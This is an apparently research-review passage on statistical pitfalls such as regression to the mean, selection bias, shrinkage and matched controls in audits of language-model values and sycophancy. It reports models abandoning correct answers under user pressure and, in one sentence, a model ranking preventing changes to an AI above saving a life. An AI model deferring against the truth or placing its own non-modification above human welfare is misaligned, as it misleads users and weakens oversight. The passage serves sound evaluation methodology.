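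He tested for noise by shuffling the version labels 1,000 times. In 95% of shuffles, at most 229 Llama questions and 299 Qwen questions improved. He reports 321 actual improvements for Llama and 306 for Qwen, both above those limits. However, swapping labels reverses a change without altering its size, so this test can show only that improvements outnumber declines. The Llama figures also conflict, since the percentages in the table correspond to 220 improvements and 206 declines, while the comparison with the shuffles uses 321 and 270. The limit of 229 is about what random directions would produce for the table's 426 changes, and 220 improvements would not exceed it.

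The index also uses one noise level for all questions, although answers vary most when accuracy is near 50%. A difference of two answers in ten counts as reliable here, but a question whose true accuracy stayed at 50% would show at least that difference in about half of all comparisons. Sampling noise can't explain Qwen's median change of 90 points, so accuracy really did change on many questions, but the number of smaller changes is uncertain.

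The index does not correct for selection either. In the invented audit, a reliable decline requires a loss of at least six answers out of 20. If the index works as intended, an unchanged item has a 2.5% chance of falling that far, but among the selected items the chance is about 7%. The auditor can fix this by comparing the retest with the shrunken estimate instead of the baseline. For an item that scored 19 of 20, a retest score would then count as a decline at 11 or lower instead of 13 or lower.

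### Correcting the leader of a ranking

Shrinkage can also correct too little. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate how much luck inflates the top score on public leaderboards of AI models. Their method is a bootstrap, which creates artificial datasets by drawing tasks at random from the real ones, with repetition. An ordinary bootstrap draws as many tasks as the benchmark has, N. Theirs draws a smaller number, m, and ranks the models again each time:

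adjustment = √(m/N) × average of (the winner's score in the resample − the same model's full score)

Like simulating from observed rates, an ordinary bootstrap treats chance gaps between close competitors as real. Resampling fewer tasks increases the noise, so nearly equal models switch ranks more often. The factor √(m/N) then scales the result back to the size of the full benchmark.

SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI systems can fix 500 real software problems. Two of the 173 systems tied for first place at 79.2%, and adjusting for luck lowers their score to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than this 0.9-point adjustment. Across 14 benchmarks, the adjustment ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To test it, Xu and colleagues selected leaders on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. The leaders' scores were overstated by an average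 of 2.38 points before the adjustment and 0.73 after it.

They also compared four corrections on 100 simulated benchmarks with known true scores.

| Correction | Remaining overstatement of the winner | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 points | 1.97 points |
| Beta shrinkage | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Repeated sample splitting | 0.06 | 1.64 |

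Shrinkage removed only 22% of the bias. It assumes a Beta distribution for the models' true scores and doesn't account for models' tendency to fail the same tasks. The wide range of scores probably also limits the correction. When 173 systems range from poor to excellent, the fitted prior is broad and barely moves any score, even though the leaders may be close together. An auditor should therefore check that the fitted distribution matches the top scores, not just the overall mean and spread.

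The bootstrap can miss luck in the scores of short value audits. An item that the model endorsed in all 20 draws scores 100% in every resample, so the bootstrap estimates no luck for such items, even though they contain most of the luck in the invented audit. Xu and colleagues also warn that the bootstrap may overcorrect when the real differences between models are about as large as the noise.

### Advice that depends on an unreliable answer

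A reliability correction can also set a standard for how strongly a model should react to a noisy answer. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the financial details of 800 real American households and asked what share of each household's savings to put in stocks. In 2007 and again in 2009, each household had rated its willingness to take risks on a four-level scale. The two versions of a household's prompt differed only in that answer.

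In the wider survey, 41% of households had changed their answer, and the two answers correlated at 0.47. Changing the answer moved the recommended share of stocks by 10.5 to 16.3 points on average, depending on the model, while repeating the same prompt moved it by 0.6 to 4.2 points. To decide how much movement the answer justified, the researchers used a formula from the psychologist Truman Kelley, which shrinks the answer x towards the level m that the household's other details predict:

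estimated attitude = m + λ(x − m), with λ = (ρ − R²)/(1 − R²)

Here ρ is the reliability of the answer and R² is the share of its variance that the other details explain. With ρ = 0.47 and R² = 0.21, λ is 0.33, so an answer one level higher should raise the estimated attitude by a third of a level. λ is lower than ρ because the household's details already explain part of the stable variation in the answers. For the honesty and loyalty items, the same formula lowers the shrinkage factor from 0.5 to about 0.43.

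The first version of the benchmark was nearly circular because it multiplied each model's normal reaction to the answer by λ, then compared the result with that same reaction. The ratio had to be close to 1/λ, or 3, whatever the model did. The researchers therefore told the models that answers to this question were very reliable, and used their reaction to that prompt in place of the normal one. By this standard, the advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should have.

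That figure depends on the assumption that a model told to trust the answer responds as it would to the client's real attitude. It also treats every change between 2007 and 2009 as noise, although the financial crisis may have changed some people's attitudes. With an assumed reliability of 0.8, the excess falls to between 1.3 and 1.5 times for six models and almost disappears for the seventh, Claude Sonnet 5.5.

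Telling the models that the answer was unreliable made most of them steadier, but it also changed their advice to people who meant what they said. The models advised clients who wanted no financial risk to hold 22% in stocks instead of 4%. Shrinking a fixed commitment towards a list of weak values is the same error.

Asking again worked much better. In a scripted test, the client's answer moved by one level, and the models asked whether the change was intended. When the client said it was a mistake, the advice moved by 1.9 points on average, compared with 33.5 when the models didn't ask. When the client confirmed the change, the models responded at least as strongly as before. Real replies might be less clear than the scripted ones, but the scripted replies gave the models new information about the particular client, which no shrinkage formula can provide.

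## What audits of model values show once selection is considered

The corrections so far apply when an auditor retests only the strongest values. Published audits of model values rarely do this. Most measure every item under both conditions, so they have no direct counterpart to the 11-point fall in the invented audit. Noise and selection still affect their results in less obvious ways, such as through the choice of headline figure or the model's answer scale.

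### New wording and new tasks

Trhlik and colleagues had five models compare 15 countries on six traits, such as which has the more interesting culture or the higher life expectancy. Each model made every comparison 20 times, in both orders, in each of five contexts: with no task, and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The analysis covers all the countries and traits, so none were selected for ranking high at baseline. For one model, Llama-3.3-70B, they also reworded the instructions, which gives a benchmark for the effect of context.

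| Llama-3.3-70B | New wording | New context |
|---|---|---|
| Country ranks that moved significantly | 8.9% (40 of 450) | 35.6% (320 of 900) |
| Tests of the underlying choices with p < 0.05 | 10% (3 of 30) | 37% (22 of 60) |
| Average shift of a country, out of 15 places | 0.36 | 1.03 (subjective traits only) |

The first row slightly overstates the contrast between context and wording. It uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, whose threshold becomes more lenient as it finds more effects. If each column formed one family of tests, a rank needed a p-value below about 0.004 to count as moved by wording, but only below about 0.018 to count as moved by context. The other two rows avoid this problem and still show an effect of context roughly three or more times that of wording.

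The researchers chose Llama-3.3-70B for this comparison because it had reacted most to context among the open-weight models. A top scorer's first result may be inflated by chance and fall when the test is repeated, a problem known as the winner's curse. The repeats are evidence against this here, because the model's significant results rose from 22 out of 60 in the original run to 31 with the new wording and to between 25 and 31 at four lower temperatures.

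Some of the headline figures reflect the most extreme of several comparisons. In a second experiment, with 50 outcomes such as saving a life or receiving money, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly in at least one of ten pairs of contexts, compared with 21.9% for a single pair. Similarly, the factor of 2.47 for exchange rates is the highest rate in five contexts divided by the lowest, while the typical shift between two contexts was a factor of 1.55. On a logarithmic scale, the larger factor is 2.06 times the smaller. The average range of five draws from a bell curve exceeds the average gap between two draws by the same ratio, so the 2.47 figure describes the same spread as the 1.55 figure but makes it look larger. Both factors would exceed 1 through noise alone, so an auditor should compare them with the factor from five repetitions in one context.

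The conclusion that context changes detailed rankings more than paraphrasing still holds after accounting for selection bias. The exact size of the shift in exchange rates is less certain.

### Repeats as a benchmark

The most direct benchmark for change over time is how closely repeated measurements agree when no time has passed. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) asked 41 models how far they agreed with statements about themselves. The questionnaire has two scales of 24 statements each. One covers experiences that developers train models to disclaim, such as distress or a wish for power, and the other covers warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning. The questionnaire also repeats two items exactly.

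Single answers correlated at 0.56 with answers to the same items about eight months earlier, and duplicates within one run correlated at 0.53. Dividing the first figure by the second estimates the correlation between the true scores on the two occasions:

0.56 / 0.53 ≈ 1.06

A correlation can't exceed 1, so the excess is due to chance, and the data are compatible with no change in how the models compare with each other. Without the duplicates, the correlation of 0.56 would look like considerable instability. If an auditor picked the models that agreed most strongly with one statement and asked them again, even a minute later, almost half of their lead would disappear. Averages over a whole scale are much steadier, with a correlation of 0.93 over the eight months.

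This benchmark is limited because it repeats only two items, and a correlation can't detect a change that moves every model by the same amount. The result also covers only models that were still available, which excludes nine of the original 50.

The researchers did use selection to build the final questionnaire. They had three versions of each item and kept the one with the best statistics. With 41 models, these statistics had standard errors of about 0.16, so the choices could have reflected noise. To test for this, the researchers split the models into two groups 100 times, repeating the whole selection in one group and scoring the result in the other. Reliability in the held-out group stayed within 0.03 of the original figures. Unlike Contreras's split by runs, splitting by model also guards against luck in which models took part.

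Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, used repeated answers to the same case as a benchmark for the effect of rewording. They gave 12 models 50 medical dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will, and asked for a recommendation ten times per case at temperature 1. For the median model, at least nine of the ten answers agreed in 82% of the cases. Physicians had screened 110 candidate dilemmas for whether they were plausible and posed a real conflict, and rejected 60. They did not consider how firmly a model answered, so the screening gives no reason to expect regression to the mean.

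Paraphrasing a case changed the recommendation less than 9% of the time, against 3% for a simple repeat. If w is the share of cases in which the new wording really changes the model's choice, and repeats flip 3% of choices anyway, then

0.09 = w × 0.97 + (1 − w) × 0.03, so w ≈ 0.06

New wording therefore changed at most about 6% of the recommendations.

The steadiness of the recommendations is well supported, but the values inferred from them are less so. The researchers labelled each option as promoting or violating autonomy, benefit to the patient, avoidance of harm, and justice, then estimated four weights from each model's choices. Other physicians who labelled the same options agreed with the original labels 70% of the time and with each other 59%. The weights were significantly unequal for 10 of 12 models but only 11 of 25 physicians. Part of that difference may be an artefact, because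 each model answered every case ten times and each physician answered once. If the test counts ten nearly identical answers as ten observations, it overstates the evidence about the models.

### Priorities in conflict and under pressure

Zhang and colleagues compared a values questionnaire with concrete dilemmas and also tested what happens under pressure. They wrote 36 scenarios around 12 pairs of opposing values. GPT-4o turned each scenario into five questions for each condition and, in a separate step, scored the answers. They kept all ten of Schwartz's values in the analysis, whatever their baseline scores.

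Between the questionnaire and the dilemmas, tradition rose by 0.78 points on a six-point scale and benevolence by 0.64, while conformity fell by 0.99 and universalism by 0.53. Regression to the mean would lower the values that had scored highest by chance, but those values should differ from model to model. On average, 7.8 of the ten models moved in the same direction on a given value, compared with the 6.2 expected from coin tosses. Sampling luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Chance effects of the wording are harder to rule out. The questionnaire has only 40 items for ten values, and every model answered the same ones, so an oddly phrased item about conformity would shift all ten models together.

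When forced into a binding choice under pressure, models tended to give less priority to pleasure and more to security and achieving goals. This result needs more caution for two reasons. The condition changes the answer format as well as the stakes, and it uses newly written questions, so some of the shift may come from the questions themselves. A second set of neutral questions, written in the same way, would show how much. The scores are also relative to each model's own average. When one value falls on such a scale, others have to rise, so a loss for pleasure and a gain for security may be one change counted twice.

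In the clearest result, models expressed a value more strongly than in a neutral answer when told to argue for its side of a conflict, and less strongly when told to argue for the other side. This order held strictly in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, compared with about 17 expected by chance. The result shows that models follow instructions to take a side, which even a system with fixed values could do.

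### Beliefs that start out equally strong

If strong commitments resist pressure better than weak ones, an auditor may want to know whether anything besides strength matters. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, addressed this for factual beliefs. They trained a classifier, called a probe, to read from a model's internal activity how probable it considers a statement. The stability of a belief P is then the share of other statements x, among those the model does not reject, that leave P above a threshold t:

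stability(P) = share of x for which Pr(P given x) > t

A model might assign equal probability to "Oslo is in Norway" and "Paris is in France" but also rate "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, which would make its belief about Oslo less stable.

The study covers 12 models and three subjects: the locations of cities, the uses of medicines, and the meanings of words. When a user challenged the models' beliefs, less stable beliefs moved further than more stable ones with similar initial probabilities in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject (83.3%). Matching beliefs by initial probability is a sensible precaution because it prevents the study from merely comparing strong beliefs with weak ones.

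However, matching on a noisy measurement removes only part of the difference. Suppose that unstable beliefs have an average probability of 0.70 and stable ones 0.90, and that the reliability of the probe is 0.8 within each group. If the auditor matches an unstable and a stable belief that both measure 0.80, their expected true values are

unstable: 0.70 + 0.8 × (0.80 − 0.70) = 0.78

stable: 0.90 + 0.8 × (0.80 − 0.90) = 0.82

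Each belief regresses towards the average of its own group, so the stable belief is still slightly stronger. The numbers in this example are invented, but in the study, probability alone predicts between 39% and 47% of the variation in stability for the median model. Some of the difference in how far the beliefs move may therefore reflect their initial strength.

The threshold t is also an extreme value, the lowest probability among all statements the probe classifies as beliefs. The lowest of many noisy estimates tends to be too low, which makes beliefs look more stable. This doesn't distort comparisons within one model and subject, where t is the same for every belief. It could affect comparisons between subjects, such as the average stability of 0.88 for city locations and 0.71 for medicines in the median model.

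A value audit could use this design by comparing items with the same baseline rate. If two items both had an observed rate of 19 of 20, the audit would first need new draws to check that their true rates are also similar.

### Whether extreme moral positions yield less

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested directly whether models yield less on strong positions. They used 78 moral dilemmas, each answered on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer option A) to 7 (strongly prefer option B). For most models, they read the probability of each answer directly instead of sampling. In this experiment, a model gave its position, read arguments from three other copies of itself, and answered again. The researchers assigned the copies' positions so that zero to three of them opposed the first answer. They measured extremity as the distance between the most probable first answer and the midpoint,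 4, and yielding as the change in that answer's probability.

Wang and Koch conclude that more extreme positions changed less under opposition in six of seven models. The table gives the coefficient for the combined effect of opposition and extremity, and they interpret a negative coefficient as stronger resistance. It also gives the odds ratio for switching answers with each further step from the midpoint. A ratio below 1 means that models were less likely to switch from more extreme answers.

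| Model | Opposition × extremity | Odds ratio for switching, per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.32 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | −0.29 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.20 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.10 | 0.33 |
| Phi-4 | −0.10 | 0.82 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.10 | 0.43 |
| Qwen-2.5 | +0.04 (not significant) | 1.14 (not significant) |

The paper does not explain how it coded opposition, so the meaning of the sign in the first column is unclear. The second column doesn't have this problem, and it points the same way. But it averages over all discussions, including those in which everyone agreed with the model, so it shows only that extreme answers switch less in general, not that they switch less under opposition.

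Regression to the mean can't by itself produce this finding, because it would make extreme positions move more. The comparison between levels of opposition also removes most of the baseline error. If P₀ is the initial probability of the first answer, and the other two terms are its probabilities after hostile and friendly discussions, then

(P_hostile − P₀) − (P_friendly − P₀) = P_hostile − P_friendly

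The baseline cancels except when someone looks at a single change score, where its influence is very large. In Wang and Koch's regressions, the coefficient of initial confidence on the change in confidence lies between about −0.7 and −1.0. A coefficient of −1 means that confidence after the discussion is unrelated to confidence before it. One likely reason is that the model sees its first answer in the transcript, labelled as its own, and when it keeps that answer it is nearly certain of it, however unsure it was at first.

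Other features of the design could produce the finding without any difference in firmness. The scale stops at 7, for example, so it can hide movement. Suppose a model's attitude to a dilemma would be 8 on a longer scale, and its answers vary around that with a standard deviation of half a step. If opposition lowers the attitude by one step, to 7, the share of answers other than 7 rises only from about 0% to 16%. The same push on an attitude of 5 raises the share of answers other than 5 from 32% to 84%. The extreme position seems far more resistant, although both attitudes moved equally. This could matter a great deal for GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max, whose first answers were at an end of the scale in more than 60% of the dilemmas.

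Models with extreme positions also face more distant opponents. The opponent is always on the other side of the midpoint, at 1, 2 or 3, which is two to four steps from a model at 5 but four to six steps from a model at 7. In a sample of 175 messages, persuasiveness as rated by another model fell by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale for each step of distance. A model at 7 therefore received arguments that were, on average, about 0.4 points less persuasive than those a model at 5 received.

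Wang and Koch acknowledge that distance and argument quality are partly entangled, and describe distance and extremity as two sides of the same principle. Their account of distance is unclear because they write that the interaction between supporters and distance is negative in every model, but in their table it is +0.046 for GPT-4o and −0.049 for Qwen-2.5.

Another problem is that the measure of yielding counts any loss of probability from the first answer, even if the model moves further from its opponents. With three supporters and no opponents, GPT-4o's confidence in its first answer fell below 50% in 19% of trials, compared with 3% when it had one supporter and two opponents. Supporters could argue for a different number on the same side, so some of these changes are probably moves from 5 to 6 or 7, which a model already at 7 can't make.

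Extreme positions mostly lost their advantage in a separate experiment that used a single written argument instead of a group. Of eight models, two resisted distant arguments significantly more when their own position was extreme, one resisted them less, and five showed no clear difference.

A fairer test would keep the distance between the model and its opponent constant, for example by comparing a model at 7 facing an opponent at 3 with a model at 5 facing an opponent at 1. It would also use arguments of equal quality and include a replay without any arguments. Without such a test, the data support the claim that answers near the ends of this scale change less often, but not the claim that the models hold the values behind them more firmly.

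In a third experiment, Wang and Koch did select on a measurement and then retest. They told each model that it had previously given an answer it had not in fact favoured, kept the trials in which the model now preferred that planted answer, and then argued against it. Seven of the eight models kept between 26% and 47% of the planted answers, and Qwen-2.5 kept 86%. In some trials that only just qualified, the model might have reverted without any counterargument, so these figures may slightly understate persistence. The bias should be small where the researchers read probabilities directly, and larger for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which they used 20 samples. Wang and Koch write in their discussion section that the counterargument dislodged only a minority of planted answers, but by these figures it dislodged the majority in seven models.

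### Stable value systems or answers to a context

Mazeika and colleagues made the best-known case for stable values in 2025. They found that a single scale of utilities fitted each model's choices well, that the fit improved as models grew, and that models from different developers came to have similar utilities. The rankings also held when the questions were translated or rephrased. They concluded that language models develop coherent value systems as they grow.

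Several later results support at least a modest version of this. In the study by Trhlik and colleagues, rankings of all 50 outcomes had an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compares different ways of asking about the same 5,144 situations. Models tended to choose the option they had rated higher on its own. The median rate across 17 usable model configurations was about 73%, with ties counted as half, and ten configurations met all the study's criteria for consistency. Many also preferred their own earlier free-form answer to answers written by others, which suggests continuity, though perhaps only of style.

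The opposing case is that any such profile depends on how the question is asked. The same configurations' value rankings correlated at 0.73 between ratings and choices, but at only 0.43 between ratings and free answers. In the self-report study by Plisiecki and colleagues, asking about a model's "functional analog" of a feeling instead of the feeling itself changed the models' order, with correlations of 0.60 and 0.43 between the two framings. Trhlik and colleagues add that a prompt without a task is not neutral. Compared with their averages across tasks, all five of their models leaned further towards countries of the Global North when given no task, and further towards the Global South when writing a video script.

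A defender of stable values can argue that a model's choices when writing a Reddit post reflect what it expects the user to want. Trhlik and colleagues accept that their data can't separate a change in preferences from a change in these expectations. They argue that the cause doesn't matter to someone relying on the audit, because a reassuring result in one context gives limited assurance about another.

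Selection bias accounts for little of this disagreement. It can't create the coherence that Mazeika and colleagues found across their whole list, since noise makes preferences look less coherent, and it can't make five models lean in the same direction in the same context. But it can exaggerate the striking examples that both sides quote. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death in six of seven world regions under the school-essay framing, but in none of them under three of the other four framings. This is one result among many combinations of models, contexts and outcomes. An auditor should repeat it with fresh draws before relying on its size, and do the same for the most alarming exchange rates from 2025.

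Measurement error may explain more than selection does. The 0.43 for free answers depends on software that infers values from text, and two such programs had a correlation of only 0.31 when compared on individual answers. Random errors average out over thousands of situations, but a consistent tendency to overlook one value does not. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore don't conclude from these profiles either that the models' values differ between formats or that they are the same.

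Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as a value. The slope for predicting one ranking from another equals their rank correlation, so the correlations between contexts can be used to estimate how far a high-ranking outcome should fall. An outcome 20 places above the middle of the 50 in one context should be about 19 places above it in another. Among the 14 outcomes about human life, where the correlation averaged 0.88, an outcome six places above the middle should be about five places above it in another context. Someone interested in whether a model prefers saving lives to receiving money will call this stable, but the model's ranking of lives in different regions is less dependable, and the exchange rates are less dependable still.

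As with wording, whether a change between contexts counts as noise depends on how "value" is defined. If a value is what a model favours across many contexts, the values that look strongest in one context will regress toward the mean in the others. A different answer elsewhere is a real difference if a value is instead what the model favours in one context. Sampling answers again in both the original contexts and new ones would separate either effect from sampling luck.

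## Selection in tests of sycophancy

Tests of sycophancy nearly always involve selection, unlike most audits of values. In a typical flip test, a model answers a question, the user pushes back, and the model answers again. The flip rate is the share of answers that change. The test compares the second answer with a single first answer, which is a noisy measurement of what the model usually says. Many tests also keep only the questions where the first answer was correct, as *Talked Out of the Truth* does.

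### Flips without pressure

Suppose a model answers a question with A in 80% of draws and B in 20%. It then answers again without pressure, and the second answer is a new draw, independent of the first.

| First answer | Share of first answers | Second answer differs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% |
| B | 20% | 80% |
| Either | 100% | 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 32% |

If A is the correct answer, the model will appear to give in 20% of the time in a test that keeps only correct first answers, and to correct itself 80% of the time in a test that keeps only wrong ones. It will therefore seem four times as likely to correct a mistake as to abandon a correct answer, although it did neither.

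This is regression to the mean with a baseline of one draw. In the invented audit, an item that the model endorses once has an expected true rate of (14 + 1)/(20 + 1), or 0.714, so the model will reject the value on the next draw in about 29% of cases. Requiring two endorsements in a row lowers this only to 27%. Repeated pushback makes chance flips more common. Over four further answers, the model that prefers A 80% of the time would give B at least once in 59% of conversations (1 − 0.8⁴).

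### The matched control

Real models read their earlier answers, so the auditor has to measure how often those answers change without influence from the user. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) does this with a protocol called SycoLens. Each replay contains a question, an answer the model has already given, one line from the user, and a request to answer again. The matched control deletes only the user's line.

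effect of a line = average over items of (flip rate with the line − flip rate without it)

Both rates start from the same first answer and use new draws, so the control does the same job as the fresh baseline in sample splitting.

Huang and Zhang ran 762,018 replays on eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their main question bank has 240 short moral accounts, such as someone pouring water on a wound to clean it, and the model classifies each action as wrong or acceptable. Each model first classified every account 21 times, and the standard replays start from an answer that matches its majority verdict. The nine user lines are either opinion lines, which state a verdict, or dispute lines, which challenge the model without stating one and range from "Are you sure?" to plain insults.

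Averaged over models, opposing opinions raised the flip rate by 12 to 13 points and the two stronger disputes by 7.5 to 8.8. "Are you sure?" and the insults added only 1.8 to 2.9 points. Models ranked similarly under different opinion lines (average correlation 0.82) and under the three civil disputes (0.88), but their rankings under opinions were almost unrelated to their rankings under disputes (−0.01). GPT-5 mini, for example, moved by 38.1 points when the user was fairly confident of the opposite verdict and by 4.7 when the user said "I don't think your answer is right".

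Huang and Zhang chose their nine main tests after a first look at the data, and they acknowledge that their correction for multiple tests doesn't cover this choice. They then used 80 new accounts and reworded lines to repeat the comparison of families. The gap between the within-family and between-family correlations fell from 0.86 to 0.65. The new wording or luck in the first result could explain the fall, but most of the gap remained.

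### Effects by closeness to the boundary

To measure how unsettled a model is about an account, Huang and Zhang use

u = 1 − |2p̂ − 1|

where p̂ is the share of the 21 first judgments that gave one of the two verdicts. The value is 0 when all 21 agree and close to 1 when they split almost evenly. Accounts with at least four judgments on the minority side moved much more than unanimous ones, by an extra 39.7 points under the fairly confident opinion and 36.5 under the milder of the two stronger disputes. Claude Sonnet 5 moved by 91.7 points on its ten least settled accounts and by 17.5 on the unanimous ones.

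Even so, the unanimous accounts supplied between 53% and 61% of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most. They did so because there were so many of them. For Sonnet 5, the published figures imply about 212 unanimous accounts out of 240, so these contributed

(212/240) × 17.5 ≈ 15.5 points

of an overall effect of 25.5.

Some of these accounts may be less settled than they look, since 21 matching answers are compatible with a minority rate of up to 13%. But misclassified accounts can't explain much of the effect. If hidden near-boundary accounts that moved by 91.7 points produced all of it, they would have to make up about 40 of the 212. An account with a true minority rate of 19% gives 21 matching answers only about 1% of the time, so the bank would need thousands of such accounts for 40 to be among the 212. Accounts with a minority rate of 5% are harder to exclude, because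 they give 21 matching answers about a third of the time.

The largest near-boundary effects are less certain. When Huang and Zhang added two more first answers for each unsettled account, the effect fell from 100 to 91.7 points for Sonnet 5, from 73.4 to 65.1 for GPT-5 mini, and from 44.4 to 38.3 for GPT-5.6 Luna. These three models had the largest effects, so regression to the mean is a likely cause. It may not be the only one, because GPT-5 mini flipped less from nearly all of its later first answers.

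### Why real models flip less than a redraw

An auditor without a matched control might subtract the flip rate expected if the model answered again without its first answer in context, such as the 20% or 80% in the example above. This correction is usually too large, because models tend to repeat an answer that is already in their context.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this directly by hiding a model's answer from it. Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, received advice from a fictitious second model, and chose again. The researchers either left its first answer visible or replaced it with "xx". The advice agreed with that answer, opposed it, or was blanked out.

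| Advice | Changes with the first answer hidden | Changes with the first answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Blanked out | About 12% | None |
| Agreeing | Near zero | None |
| Opposing | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

The 12% is derived from the averages rather than published. It is the expected flip rate from sampling and small prompt changes when the model can't see its answer. An auditor who subtracted it from the 39.2% would conclude that opposing advice adds only 27 points. The correct control is the row with blank advice and a visible answer, where no answers flipped, so the effect is the full 39 points.

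The model didn't just copy the answer it saw. In a separate task about even numbers, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the model's correct answer with the wrong one, and the model changed that wrong answer 74.5% of the time. When its own answer was visible, it changed it 8.8% of the time. The model also switched less often when its initial confidence was higher. With its first answer hidden, it usually followed opposing advice if its confidence was below 0.77, even when the prompt described the adviser as 50% accurate, which is no better than guessing between two options.

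In SycoLens, a visible answer has the same effect even when the model rarely gives that answer. The next table covers 321 model-account combinations in which at least one of the 21 first judgments was on the minority side. Huang and Zhang put a minority verdict in the model's earlier turn and asked again without pressure.

| Earlier answer in the conversation | Flips back to the usual verdict |
|---|---|
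| Ignored (memoryless redraw) | 79% |
| Minority verdict alone | 42% |
| The model's own minority answer | 33% |
| Minority verdict with a rationale | 31% |
| Minority verdict with a rationale twice as long | 29% |

For the model's own minority answers, the redraw baseline is 46 points too high. No fixed correction would suit all models, because the size of the error differs between them. On a set of arithmetic questions, three models changed at most 1.1% of their answers without pressure, although redraws would have differed 27% to 41% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed far more of its answers.

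### Returning to the usual answer

When the user stated the majority verdict with fair confidence, nine of ten models abandoned their own minority answers more often than in the control, by 32.5 to 76.8 points. The tenth, Claude Opus 5, showed no detectable change. Huang and Zhang interpret these increases mostly as a return to the model's usual answer, although the figures look like extreme sycophancy.

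The table above supports this reading. If pressure only made the model disregard its earlier answer, the flip rate would rise from about 33% to about 79%. This 46-point increase is well within the observed range and involves no deference to the user's opinion. Huang and Zhang also report that the return hardly depended on what the user said, although eight of the ten models were less likely to abandon the minority answer after a line that endorsed it.

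A matched control is therefore not enough to interpret flips from unusual first answers. Flips from an answer the model gives in every sample are better evidence of deference, because a model that ignored its first answer and answered afresh would almost always repeat it. An auditor can distinguish the two cases by sampling several first answers to each question and reporting flips from usual and unusual answers separately.

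### What the control leaves in

The calculated effect of pressure, which is the flip rate under pressure minus the control flip rate, can grow because the control rate fell. Longer rationales made models abandon minority answers less often without pressure but hardly changed how often they did so under pressure, so the calculated effect increased. In another comparison, the effect was 9.0 points smaller for a planted minority verdict than for the model's own minority answer. The flip rates under pressure were nearly identical, and the difference came from the control rates. An auditor should report both flip rates as well as the difference.

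The control also can't remove a distortion that appears only under pressure. Huang and Zhang repeated their tests with yes/no questions, asking in some replays whether the action was wrong and in others whether it was acceptable. Pressure pushed many models towards "no" in both phrasings, even though the two "no" answers imply opposite verdicts. The largest shift in their measure of this bias was 26.4 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A test with only one phrasing would count half of that, about 13 points, as a change of verdict. Averaging the two phrasings cancels the bias only if neither phrasing's rate of "no" answers is already close to 0% or 100%.

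Comparisons between kinds of pressure need matching too. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) examined SycEval, a benchmark whose designers reported more sycophancy when the user objects before the model answers than when the user objects afterwards. At the two milder levels of pressure, however, only the early objections named an alternative answer. When Gupta and colleagues named an answer in both, the early objections had the weaker effect in three of five tests. Naming an answer raised agreement with the user by 14 to 49 points in those five tests.

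### Corrections and capitulations

Changing an answer is good if the first answer was wrong. Counting changes towards and away from the truth separately is therefore better than using a single flip rate, but the opening example shows why the two rates aren't directly comparable. A memoryless model that is right 80% of the time corrects 80% of its wrong answers and abandons 20% of its correct ones, a difference of +60 points. On a question where it is wrong 80% of the time, the difference is −60 points.

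Huang and Zhang use this symmetry to isolate the effect of truth. In their arithmetic questions, a model must follow a number through many rounds of a small program and report whether it ends above a threshold. After subtracting the matched control, they calculate the difference between wrong and correct first answers. They do this separately for questions the model usually gets right and questions it usually gets wrong, then average the two differences. The average is zero for the memoryless model.

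| Model, under a fairly confident opposing opinion | Usually right | Usually wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +60.7 | +41.4 | +51.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −26.3 | −6.8 | −16.5 |

Pressure made Sonnet 4.6 abandon wrong answers much more than correct ones, while Haiku 4.5 did the reverse. The written replies are consistent with this. Sonnet 4.6 showed new calculations in 15% of control replies but in 70% to 91% of replies under four of the six civil lines, and most of those calculations reached the correct answer. Haiku 4.5 often switched without showing any work. The averages come from only seven and eight questions that the models usually got wrong, and they assume that being the minority answer has the same effect in both groups.

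In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested 14 models on about 42,000 factual questions. They distinguish four rates, based on whether the model answered correctly when the user gave no opinion and whether the user's opinion was correct.

| Answer without an opinion | User's opinion | Change counted | Name of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | To a wrong answer | Sycophancy |
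| Correct | Correct | To a wrong answer | Regression |
| Wrong | Correct | To the correct answer | Correction |
| Wrong | Wrong | To the correct answer | Self-correction |

Deference can't explain the second and fourth rates, because the model moves against the user's opinion. These rates show roughly how easily answers change when the prompt does. Seo and colleagues used settings that made repeated answers identical, which rules out sampling noise, but a first answer may still depend partly on the exact prompt.

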